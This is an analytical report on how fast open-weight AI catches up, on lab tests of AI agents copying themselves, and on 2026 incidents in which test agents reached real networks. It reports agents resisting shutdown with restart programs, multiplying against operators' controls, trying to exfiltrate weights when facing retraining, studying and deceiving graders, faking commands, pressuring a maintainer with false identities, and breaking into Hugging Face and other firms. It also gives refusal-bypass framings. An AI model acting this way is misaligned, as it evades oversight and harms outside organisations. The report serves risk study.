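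These figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because testers run open-weight models through outside companies, and a badly configured service can make a model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's index also leaves out unreleased closed models, which may be the most capable of all.

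Hacking ability matters most for an outbreak, and here too open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag in cyber capabilities was four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures can't be compared to tell whether the gap is still closing.

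AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before people can download similarly capable models without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have given defenders until between August and November.

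A user still needs a computer that can run the model. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models within a year. Larger open-weight models need rented machines but can still be cheap to use. DeepSeek's R1, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Most people will wait much less time for a given capability than the years in the table of training costs, because they only need somebody with several million dollars to train a comparable model and publish the weights. The wait therefore depends on what a fairly small number of companies decide to publish. If they all stopped publishing, newcomers would have to steal a model or wait the years in the table to train their own.

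### Openness and the option to wait

Openness also affects how careful the leading developer can be without being overtaken. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines a developer whose system works but needs six more months of safety work, which nobody could have done before the system existed. If rivals are close behind, a developer that does this work may lose the lead to someone less careful. With enough rivals, at least one will probably be willing to continue without adequate safeguards.

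With open-weight models four months behind, as in 2026, the public would have models as good as the one under repair two months before such a developer finished the work. Closed competitors might have overtaken the developer even earlier. Bostrom similarly warns that if safety measures make a system run a hundred times slower, only a developer with a long lead can use them without being overtaken.

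Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Free software and published ideas spread useful technology quickly and at little cost, and they make it harder for a small group to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Outsiders can look for dangers that the developer has missed. He thinks this outside scrutiny may help safety more than capability, because a developer gets constant feedback on whether its system works and much less on whether it is safe. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits even when a rival wins.

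His verdict depends on what a developer discloses. Sharing methods for controlling AI seems clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about a project's goals and governance is generally welcome. Publishing source code and scientific results is harder to judge and depends on timing. An idea published decades before superintelligence would probably have spread anyway, so publishing it early does little harm. A developer could therefore start open and become secretive as superintelligence approaches, but people would then have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the final system.

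### A small risk taken many times

When enough people run capable AI systems, even a very small risk from each can add up to a large one. If each operator has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent with 10 operators and 63 per cent with 1,000.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter found it plausible that someone able to build misaligned general AI would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing so. About a hundred groups would then have the ability before one used it. The commenter thought that laws, natural caution or early accidents that frightened people might keep the figure this low. Others were more pessimistic. One had met only two people who considered building general AI an important personal goal, and one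 of them claimed to be "prepared to walk over bodies" for it. Another doubted that early accidents would provide much warning, because a system capable of serious damage might also foresee the human reaction and wait.

Independence is even harder to justify as an assumption than the number itself, because copies of one model tend to share its faults. Bostrom adds that openness increases the number of developers but also encourages them to use the same code and algorithms, so its effect on diversity is unclear.

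Shared faults can greatly reduce the chance of at least one disaster. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a popular method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each operator has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't, nobody causes one. The average risk per operator is still 0.1 per cent. The last column shows the most extreme case, in which every operator's system fails or none does.

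| Number of operators | Independent risks | Possible shared flaw | All fail or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |

If all operators use the same method, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the probability of any disaster never exceeds 10 per cent, however many operators there are. But if the method is flawed and there are 10,000 operators, about 100 of them will cause disasters. A society that could contain one disaster might not be able to contain a hundred, especially if they happened at about the same time. One participant in the discussion of Bergal's post feared that copies of the same system would coordinate closely enough to act as a single agent. Another replied that companies want systems that serve their own customers, and that two copies trained to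 compete don't necessarily share a goal.

The calculation also assumes that each disaster goes unopposed. Existing systems might prevent some of them, and open-weight models can help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

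An experiment with the newer GLM-5.3 supports the critic. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found the weaknesses and published the fixes, but users were still open to attack until they received them.

This delay would matter less if defence were generally easier than attack. Bostrom worries that attack could be easier, as with a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. With many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt. He later generalised this concern into the vulnerable world hypothesis.

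### Counting the ways to survive

In the 2022 essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen estimates the probability that humanity would survive if general AI arrived by 2070. He considers agents that plan over the long term, satisfy the six assumptions in his argument about reward, and are capable of taking over the world. He lists the ways people might avoid being killed by such an agent and gives each a deliberately optimistic probability.

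| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments outlaw dangerous agents and enforce the law | 20% |
| A group acts without every government's permission and stops everyone, using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A group does the same with very advanced AI that avoids the six assumptions | 13% |
| Nobody prevents dangerous agents, but fewer than ten careless developers of either kind ever run one | 3% |
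| Careless developers run many, but at least one assumption fails for every agent | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

The total leaves at least a 39 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Cohen adds the probabilities as though no two of the events could happen together, which gives the highest chance of survival that the individual figures allow. If the events were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 48 per cent.

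He counts two kinds of developer as careless. Both run very advanced long-term agents and want them to do more than imitate humans. Some believe that almost any design is safe. Others fear a catastrophe but do not try to avoid the assumptions behind his argument, perhaps because they have never come across it or find it silly. He gives a 3 per cent chance that fewer than ten developers of each kind will ever exist, and generously assumes that in that case they cause no harm.

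All these numbers are personal judgements, and the 10 per cent for failed assumptions is especially open to dispute. It depends on what goals trained agents acquire, which nobody can yet predict with much confidence. Raising it to 50 per cent and treating the five possibilities as independent would give a survival chance of about 71 per cent.

The 3 per cent figure for careless developers depends on cost, because cost determines how many developers can run such an agent. If only 20 organisations in the world could afford to, up to nine of them, or just under half, could be careless. With 1,000 developers, fewer than 1 per cent could be careless, and with 100,000, fewer than 1 in 10,000.

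## Laboratory tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves

An AI agent that could copy itself could spread even if no company published its weights and no newcomer rebuilt it. To do this without human help, it would have to complete four stages. First, it must obtain a model's weights, either its own or another model's. Second, it must gain access to a machine with enough computing power to run them. Third, it must install the weights there, along with its harness (the software that carries out the model's commands), and get the copy working. Fourth, the copy must persist, which means surviving restarts of the machine and attempts to remove it.

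Most laboratory tests cover two or three of these stages, and the researchers supply the rest. An agent that installs itself nine times in ten when given a password might never get one by itself. Most tests also tell the agent to make the copy, so they measure whether it can copy itself but reveal little about whether it would do so unasked.

### Separate tasks, 2023 to 2025

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran one of the first evaluations. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. They judged all 12 to be easier than surviving and multiplying unaided on the internet. One of the easiest was to find a password in a file system. A harder one was to install GPT-J, a small language model, on a rented server. Another was to write a script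 to restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. The researchers supplied the cloud account, and GPT-J's weights were already public.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often wrote sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover when something went wrong. One agent, told to trick a volunteer student into giving up a university password, researched a different person with the same name. It also refused ten times during that run to continue. Each time, the researchers replaced the refusal with a more compliant response and let the agent continue, because they wanted to measure what it could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

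Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild. They warned that the same models could be more dangerous than the tests showed if someone trained them further or wrote a better harness, and that the result gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

In 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, which separately tests whether AI agents can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, install a model and persist. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks. The scoring is generous, because a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in only 6.7 per cent of single attempts has about a 50 per cent chance of solving the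 task (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5).

RepliBench also never tests the whole sequence in a single run. If one failure ended the attempt, an agent that passed each of the four stages half the time would complete the sequence in only about 6 per cent of its attempts (0.5⁴).

Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of models' ability to self-replicate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Meanwhile, developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

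### Copying onto a machine the researchers provided

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the sequence in a single task. The researchers, at Fudan University, gave 32 models the same harness and told each one to start a running copy of itself on a second machine. They used open-weight models because a copy of a closed model would still depend on its developer's servers.

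The researchers made the first half of the task easy by putting the address and passkey for the second machine, which had a data-centre chip, in the prompt and the agent's own weights in a nearby folder. The agent still had to work out how its own program fitted together, move the files and start the copy. It also had to notice that the list of required software was missing some items, which the researchers had deliberately left out. The copy had to answer a greeting and run independently of the original.

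Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best, built on models from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen series, succeeded in seven trials. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on a general test tended to copy themselves more often (correlation 0.69).

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 89 per cent. A system with a true rate of 26 per cent would fail all ten trials about one time in twenty, so some of the 21 systems that failed may have been able to copy themselves.

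OpenAI and Google DeepMind had concluded from their own tests that their models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues think those tests failed to draw out what the models could do, but they couldn't check because the companies had not published enough detail about their harnesses. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since the companies' tests included obstacles such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, whereas Pan and colleagues supplied the login.

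The researchers also tested one model, Qwen2.5-72B, in harsher conditions. When the second machine had too little disk space, the agent deleted existing files. When other services occupied the network connections it needed, it shut them down. In a further test, they told it to prevent its process from being killed. It set up a background program that immediately restarted it when the researchers killed it. This is a simple form of persistence, and the researchers did not try very hard to defeat it.

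### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested whether agents could also break into a server, which the Fudan tests had not required. A single prompt told the agent to get into a named server, find the login details for it, and install a complete copy of a model and its harness there, with no further help. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered questions.

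The targets were easy to break into. Each server ran a web application with a single flaw of a common, easily exploited type, and had no intrusion detection or other defences. The application also stored the server's login details where an intruder could read them, which real applications rarely do. Every target had suitable chips and enough space for the weights.

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models are closed, so they instead installed Qwen3.5-122B from files the researchers had put on the starting machine. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

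| Agent | Model installed | Runs | Took full control of target | Copied weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
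| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Claude's success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. With 36 runs each, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 2 to 18 per cent and 65 to 90 per cent, so chance can't explain the change. OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 132 runs, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36.

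Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, so Claude's later improvement didn't come from better hacking. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, which fill about 119 gigabytes. Opus 4.5 generally moved them but seldom got the copy to answer, and Opus 4.6 could do both. Moving the weights and getting the copy to answer take ordinary system administration skills, which developers have strong commercial reasons to improve. Training models to be bad at hacking would not necessarily slow down this part of replication.

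The 81 per cent figure measures how often Opus 4.6 got Qwen3.5-122B running on a new server, not how often it copied itself. Any further copying from that server would depend on Qwen, which succeeded in 19 per cent of its own runs. To copy itself, Claude would have to take its weights from Anthropic and get access to machines powerful enough to run them, and the experiment tested neither.

Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will do as they catch up. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at this task, as AISI found for hacking, they would have reached Opus 4.6's rate between June and September 2026. This is only a guess, because most of Claude's progress was in installing models, not hacking.

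The comparison between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4, both at 33 per cent, is not quite fair either. GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model and did everything in one session, whereas the Qwen agent passed the installation to a second agent that started with an empty memory. But the Qwen result is more relevant to an outbreak than GPT-5.4's, because the Qwen model runs on a single data-centre chip that anyone can rent for $1 to $2 an hour.

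### From one copy to the next

For a population to grow, the copies must also be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested this by sending the copies that Qwen3.5-122B had set up against further targets. The first generation of copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs, or 9 per cent. The next generation succeeded in 6 of 94 runs, or 6 per cent, excluding runs in which it refused. At 9 per cent, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to make another, even against servers this weak. The targets had different flaws, so the fall from 19 to 6 per cent doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation.

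In these runs the researchers usually launched each new attack themselves. They also set up a chain that ran without them, using Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single prompt on the first machine, the agent broke into the second, installed itself, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and so on. The fourth machine was running a working copy after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The test shows that such a chain can happen but doesn't measure how often it would.

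Even then, the researchers had put each copy's next target at a known address. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search for a server that it can reach and break into, and that has the chips to run a model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

### A worm that looks for its own way in

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to look for whatever flaws each machine has. The researchers, led from the University of Toronto, programmed the worm to copy itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI agents are inclined to do so. They left out features that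 would hide the worm and ran it on an isolated network.

The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness of a kind found in real company networks. The researchers released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies was five generations on average and seven in the most successful runs.

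The worm did this with an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. Earlier evaluators had dismissed such small models as too weak. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to their harness, which keeps a memory of past attempts and gives the model relevant background when needed. With that help, the worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model was trained. This supports the 2023 warning from METR's researchers that one agent's failure in a test is little evidence of what the same model could do in another agent.

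Individual agents gained full control in only 44 per cent of attempts, and the most common cause of failure was mistakes in the attack code. The worm could keep trying until an attack worked, but on a real network each failure might alert somebody.

Most of the 20.4 copies could not run a model by themselves, because only five of the 33 machines were meant to have suitable chips. On the others, the copy was a small program that sent requests to a model elsewhere. In the main runs, the researchers ran every model on a shared pool of chips, so the worm didn't have to install a model. They tested installation separately, on machines with chips attached, and the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

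This arrangement lets a worm spread to cheap devices that cannot hold the weights, so it needs far fewer machines with powerful chips. But the small copies stop working if every machine running a model goes offline.

The table compares which stages each group tested and which it supplied.

| Test | Obtain weights | Gain a machine | Install and run | Persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Public model | Account supplied | Tested with another model | Separate task |
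| RepliBench | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied | Login supplied | Tested | One scenario, on instruction |
| Air and colleagues | Supplied | Tested on weak, named targets | Tested | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues | Supplied | Tested on planted weaknesses | Tested separately | Seven-day runs |

In the tests that combined several stages, no agent had to steal weights from a developer that was guarding them. This hardly matters for an open-weight model. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent decided on its own to download the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them across. But stealing the weights of a closed model could be the hardest stage.

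### Whether an agent would do it unasked

Someone who wants to start an outbreak can instruct a model to copy itself, as the researchers did, so the model only has to be capable and obey. Air and colleagues found that models refused inconsistently. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, never against the second, and in 78 per cent of runs at the third step. GPT-5.4 refused 56 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 10 per cent, and Opus 4 never. Describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test could get round the Qwen models' refusals, and users can also train those refusals away.

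When nobody tells an agent to copy itself, its inclination to do so matters. Pan and colleagues report one case in which they asked an agent to read a notice about a system upgrade and to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The notice said that the old version, which was the agent itself, would shut down permanently. The agent copied itself to another server. Nobody had mentioned copying, but the request for persistent operation strongly suggested it, and one case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

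Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested the question more systematically. They put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster, a group of machines that can run many copies of the same program, and did not mention replication. In the first scenario, the agent had to restore an overloaded service to a healthy state. Claude Sonnet 4 started extra copies in all ten trials, averaging two per trial and never exceeding what the task needed. Qwen2.5-72B also did so in all ten trials, but it averaged 6.6 copies per trial and exceeded the need every time.

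Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That seems too strong. A human engineer would also add copies to an overloaded service, and the agents already had access to the cluster, where a single command was enough to add them. The closed models' weights stayed on their developers' servers throughout, and the agents copied only the program that called the models. The first scenario is better evidence of how wasteful an agent is than of whether it would try to spread.

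In the second, more troubling scenario, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to free resources, while the agent's main mission was to keep the service available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created too many copies in seven of ten trials, though it had never done so in the first scenario. In seven trials it also set up a separate service that the automated process did not control, which defeated the operators' attempt to save resources.

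This fits Bostrom's argument about self-preservation, but the operators had given the agent the goal of staying in operation. A stronger test would be to give the agent an unrelated goal, such as writing a report, and see whether it took the same step.

Some of the copying was also a mistake. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already created a working replacement. It then detected that the original service was still shrinking, wrongly inferred that more was needed, and created another. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most copies, 90 in ten trials, but moved the service out of reach only twice.

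Liu and colleagues' report doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings, because it comes from the same Shanghai laboratory, uses the same instruction and gives almost the same figures. The one clear difference is that the results for Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning are swapped. In one report, reasoning reduced excessive copying from seven trials in ten to four, and in the other it increased copying from four to seven. Zhang and colleagues' risk scores are possible only if reasoning reduced copying, so the error is probably in their table.

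Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a threat of shutdown would make agents break a rule. When they told agents on the overloaded service not to use any of the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When they added that failure would lead to its replacement, it made copies in three. They see this as a sign that self-preservation can override a constraint, but the difference is a single trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under either set of instructions. According to the results table, Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial despite the ban, which contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the Claude models stopped completely.

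Other tests suggest that whether a model tries to copy itself depends on its circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model tried to send out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. AISI, by contrast, has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models became much better at it. A model that almost never tries to copy itself in ordinary use may therefore still try often in a situation that its developers did not think to test.

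*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the Fudan tests and RepliBench gave conflicting results. The assessment covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the rise to 81 per cent or the Toronto worm. Those later results resolve part of the doubt about whether agents can replicate, but they also came from artificial networks. The assessment suggests that researchers may be unable to run highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. They can't release an agent on the open internet to see whether it multiplies. The nearest substitute is to study cases in which agents reached real networks by accident, as some did in 2026.

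## What AI agents did on real networks in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic and AISI then disclosed that agents in their own tests had acted against real organisations. Nobody had meant the agents to attack these real targets, so the incidents can't be used to measure success rates as laboratory tests can.

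### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves the attack worked. The instructions clearly allowed only the specified weakness, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

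Some of the tasks were impossible because the named weakness could not lead to the flag. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

The agents had no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents installed software from an internal package store that did not keep their activity separate and had flaws nobody knew about. They used the store to make contact with each other and to get out of their restricted environment.

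OpenAI had missed warnings for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The store crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy with tighter restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July.

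A day later, the agents had found a new way to exchange messages and another route to the internet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined the new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

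On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access in several. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, write that the break-in looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

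OpenAI found its agents because of a different intrusion, after an alert on 19 July showed unusual activity inside its own research systems. The next day, staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised. OpenAI then stopped the tests, twelve days after the agents had first reached the internet in that round. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

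### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. They did not simply submit it, because they assumed in their written reasoning that a grader would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score without accessing Hugging Face.

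Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, more than to steal answers. They used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. About 60 agents primarily wanted to learn about the grader, and about 30 primarily wanted to find solutions or records. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions.

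An agent that steals an answer is cheating at its task, but one that studies the grader in order to deceive it is trying to interfere with the source of its score, which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted much more capable agents would do. Turner's point that a trained network need not aim at reward still holds in general, but these agents did aim explicitly at a passing score. Their records don't show that they would have sought control of any score after the test.

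The agents also gathered access because it was generally useful, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected. They did less to protect themselves. Some agreed to experiments that would probably crash their own runs, because the results could help the others. Many of these volunteers had already seen the calculated flag, so they expected to fail. This fits Bostrom's argument, because an agent that expects to fail anyway has little reason to keep itself running.

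In their reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined in. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

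About 7 per cent of the records contained successful tests of a method that made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. In their reasoning, the agents linked this to fooling the grader, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 25 earlier cases that combined overreach with deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. It isn't clear how far what happened in July went beyond those cases. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the records OpenAI gave them.

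These findings about motive are provisional. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions with the investigators, who did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### Anthropic's and AISI's disclosures

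OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such cases, notes that four of the runs affected the same organisation and that the earliest incident happened in April. That incident therefore went unnoticed for about three months.

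Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent hunts for hidden data in systems built to be attacked. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access. But Irregular, a testing partner, had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Claude had no barrier to break through, and it had good reason to treat any machine it found as part of the exercise.

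That excuse became weaker once there were signs that the targets were real. According to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026), the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) each responded differently to those signs. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations after the review (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*).

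AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In 10 of these, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

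In cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to press its maintainer to accept it (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison 2026). Staff noticed unusual data transfers out of AISI's systems on 28 July, declared an incident and ended the tests. The main gap was in the agents' instructions, which did not explicitly say what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

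Unsanctioned action occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, compared with about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. All of AISI's agents had internet access, but many of Anthropic's may never have found a connection, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Claude behaved better in Anthropic's tests.

Less is known about several other cases. The security vendor CultureAI reports that another misconfigured test let a Meta model exploit a flaw in an outside service, and that Irregular later told Meta. OpenAI disclosed a further hacking incident in the same week as AISI's, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had also disclosed its agents' use of a public wiki as a message board.

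### How far the agents got

The table compares these cases using Sourbut's distinction between breaking in, breaking out, infiltration and full escape. Here the first three terms have their ordinary meanings, and an agent counts as fully escaped if it runs on machines its developer doesn't control.

| Incident | Broke out of the test | Broke into outside systems | Infiltrated an organisation | Escaped fully |
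|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Yes | Yes | Arguably, OpenAI itself | No known case |
| Claude in Anthropic's review | No, a partner left the test open | Yes, three organisations | No known case | No known case |
| AISI's test agents | No, AISI gave them access | No known success | Tried to influence a software project | No known case |

The entry for infiltration at OpenAI is debatable. Agents held administrator rights in its research systems and created 22 administrator accounts, which responders removed on 20 July. But the agents did this to pass a test, and OpenAI found no evidence that any of its other work had run the altered software they planted in the store. Someone who uses "infiltration" only for a lasting, hidden effort to steer an organisation would enter "No".

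None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an agent running and maintaining copies of itself outside its developer's control. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine rented by another company's customer, but the model choosing those commands ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping the model. The Toronto worm's smaller copies also depended on a model running elsewhere.

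Even after a run ended, though, later agents could use what it had gained. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI erased the first message board in early July, but the research model had trained while that board existed, and agents built on that model soon set up another.

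In an Associated Press article republished by Business Standard, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely soon. He wanted evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems, and he noted that the smartest models need huge data centres to run. Air and colleagues had already shown self-replication in the laboratory, though only on weakly defended servers. His point about data centres is stronger, but it applies to the largest models, not to smaller ones that fit on a single chip.

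### Trained behaviour or an early warning

Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face hack an example of negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue.

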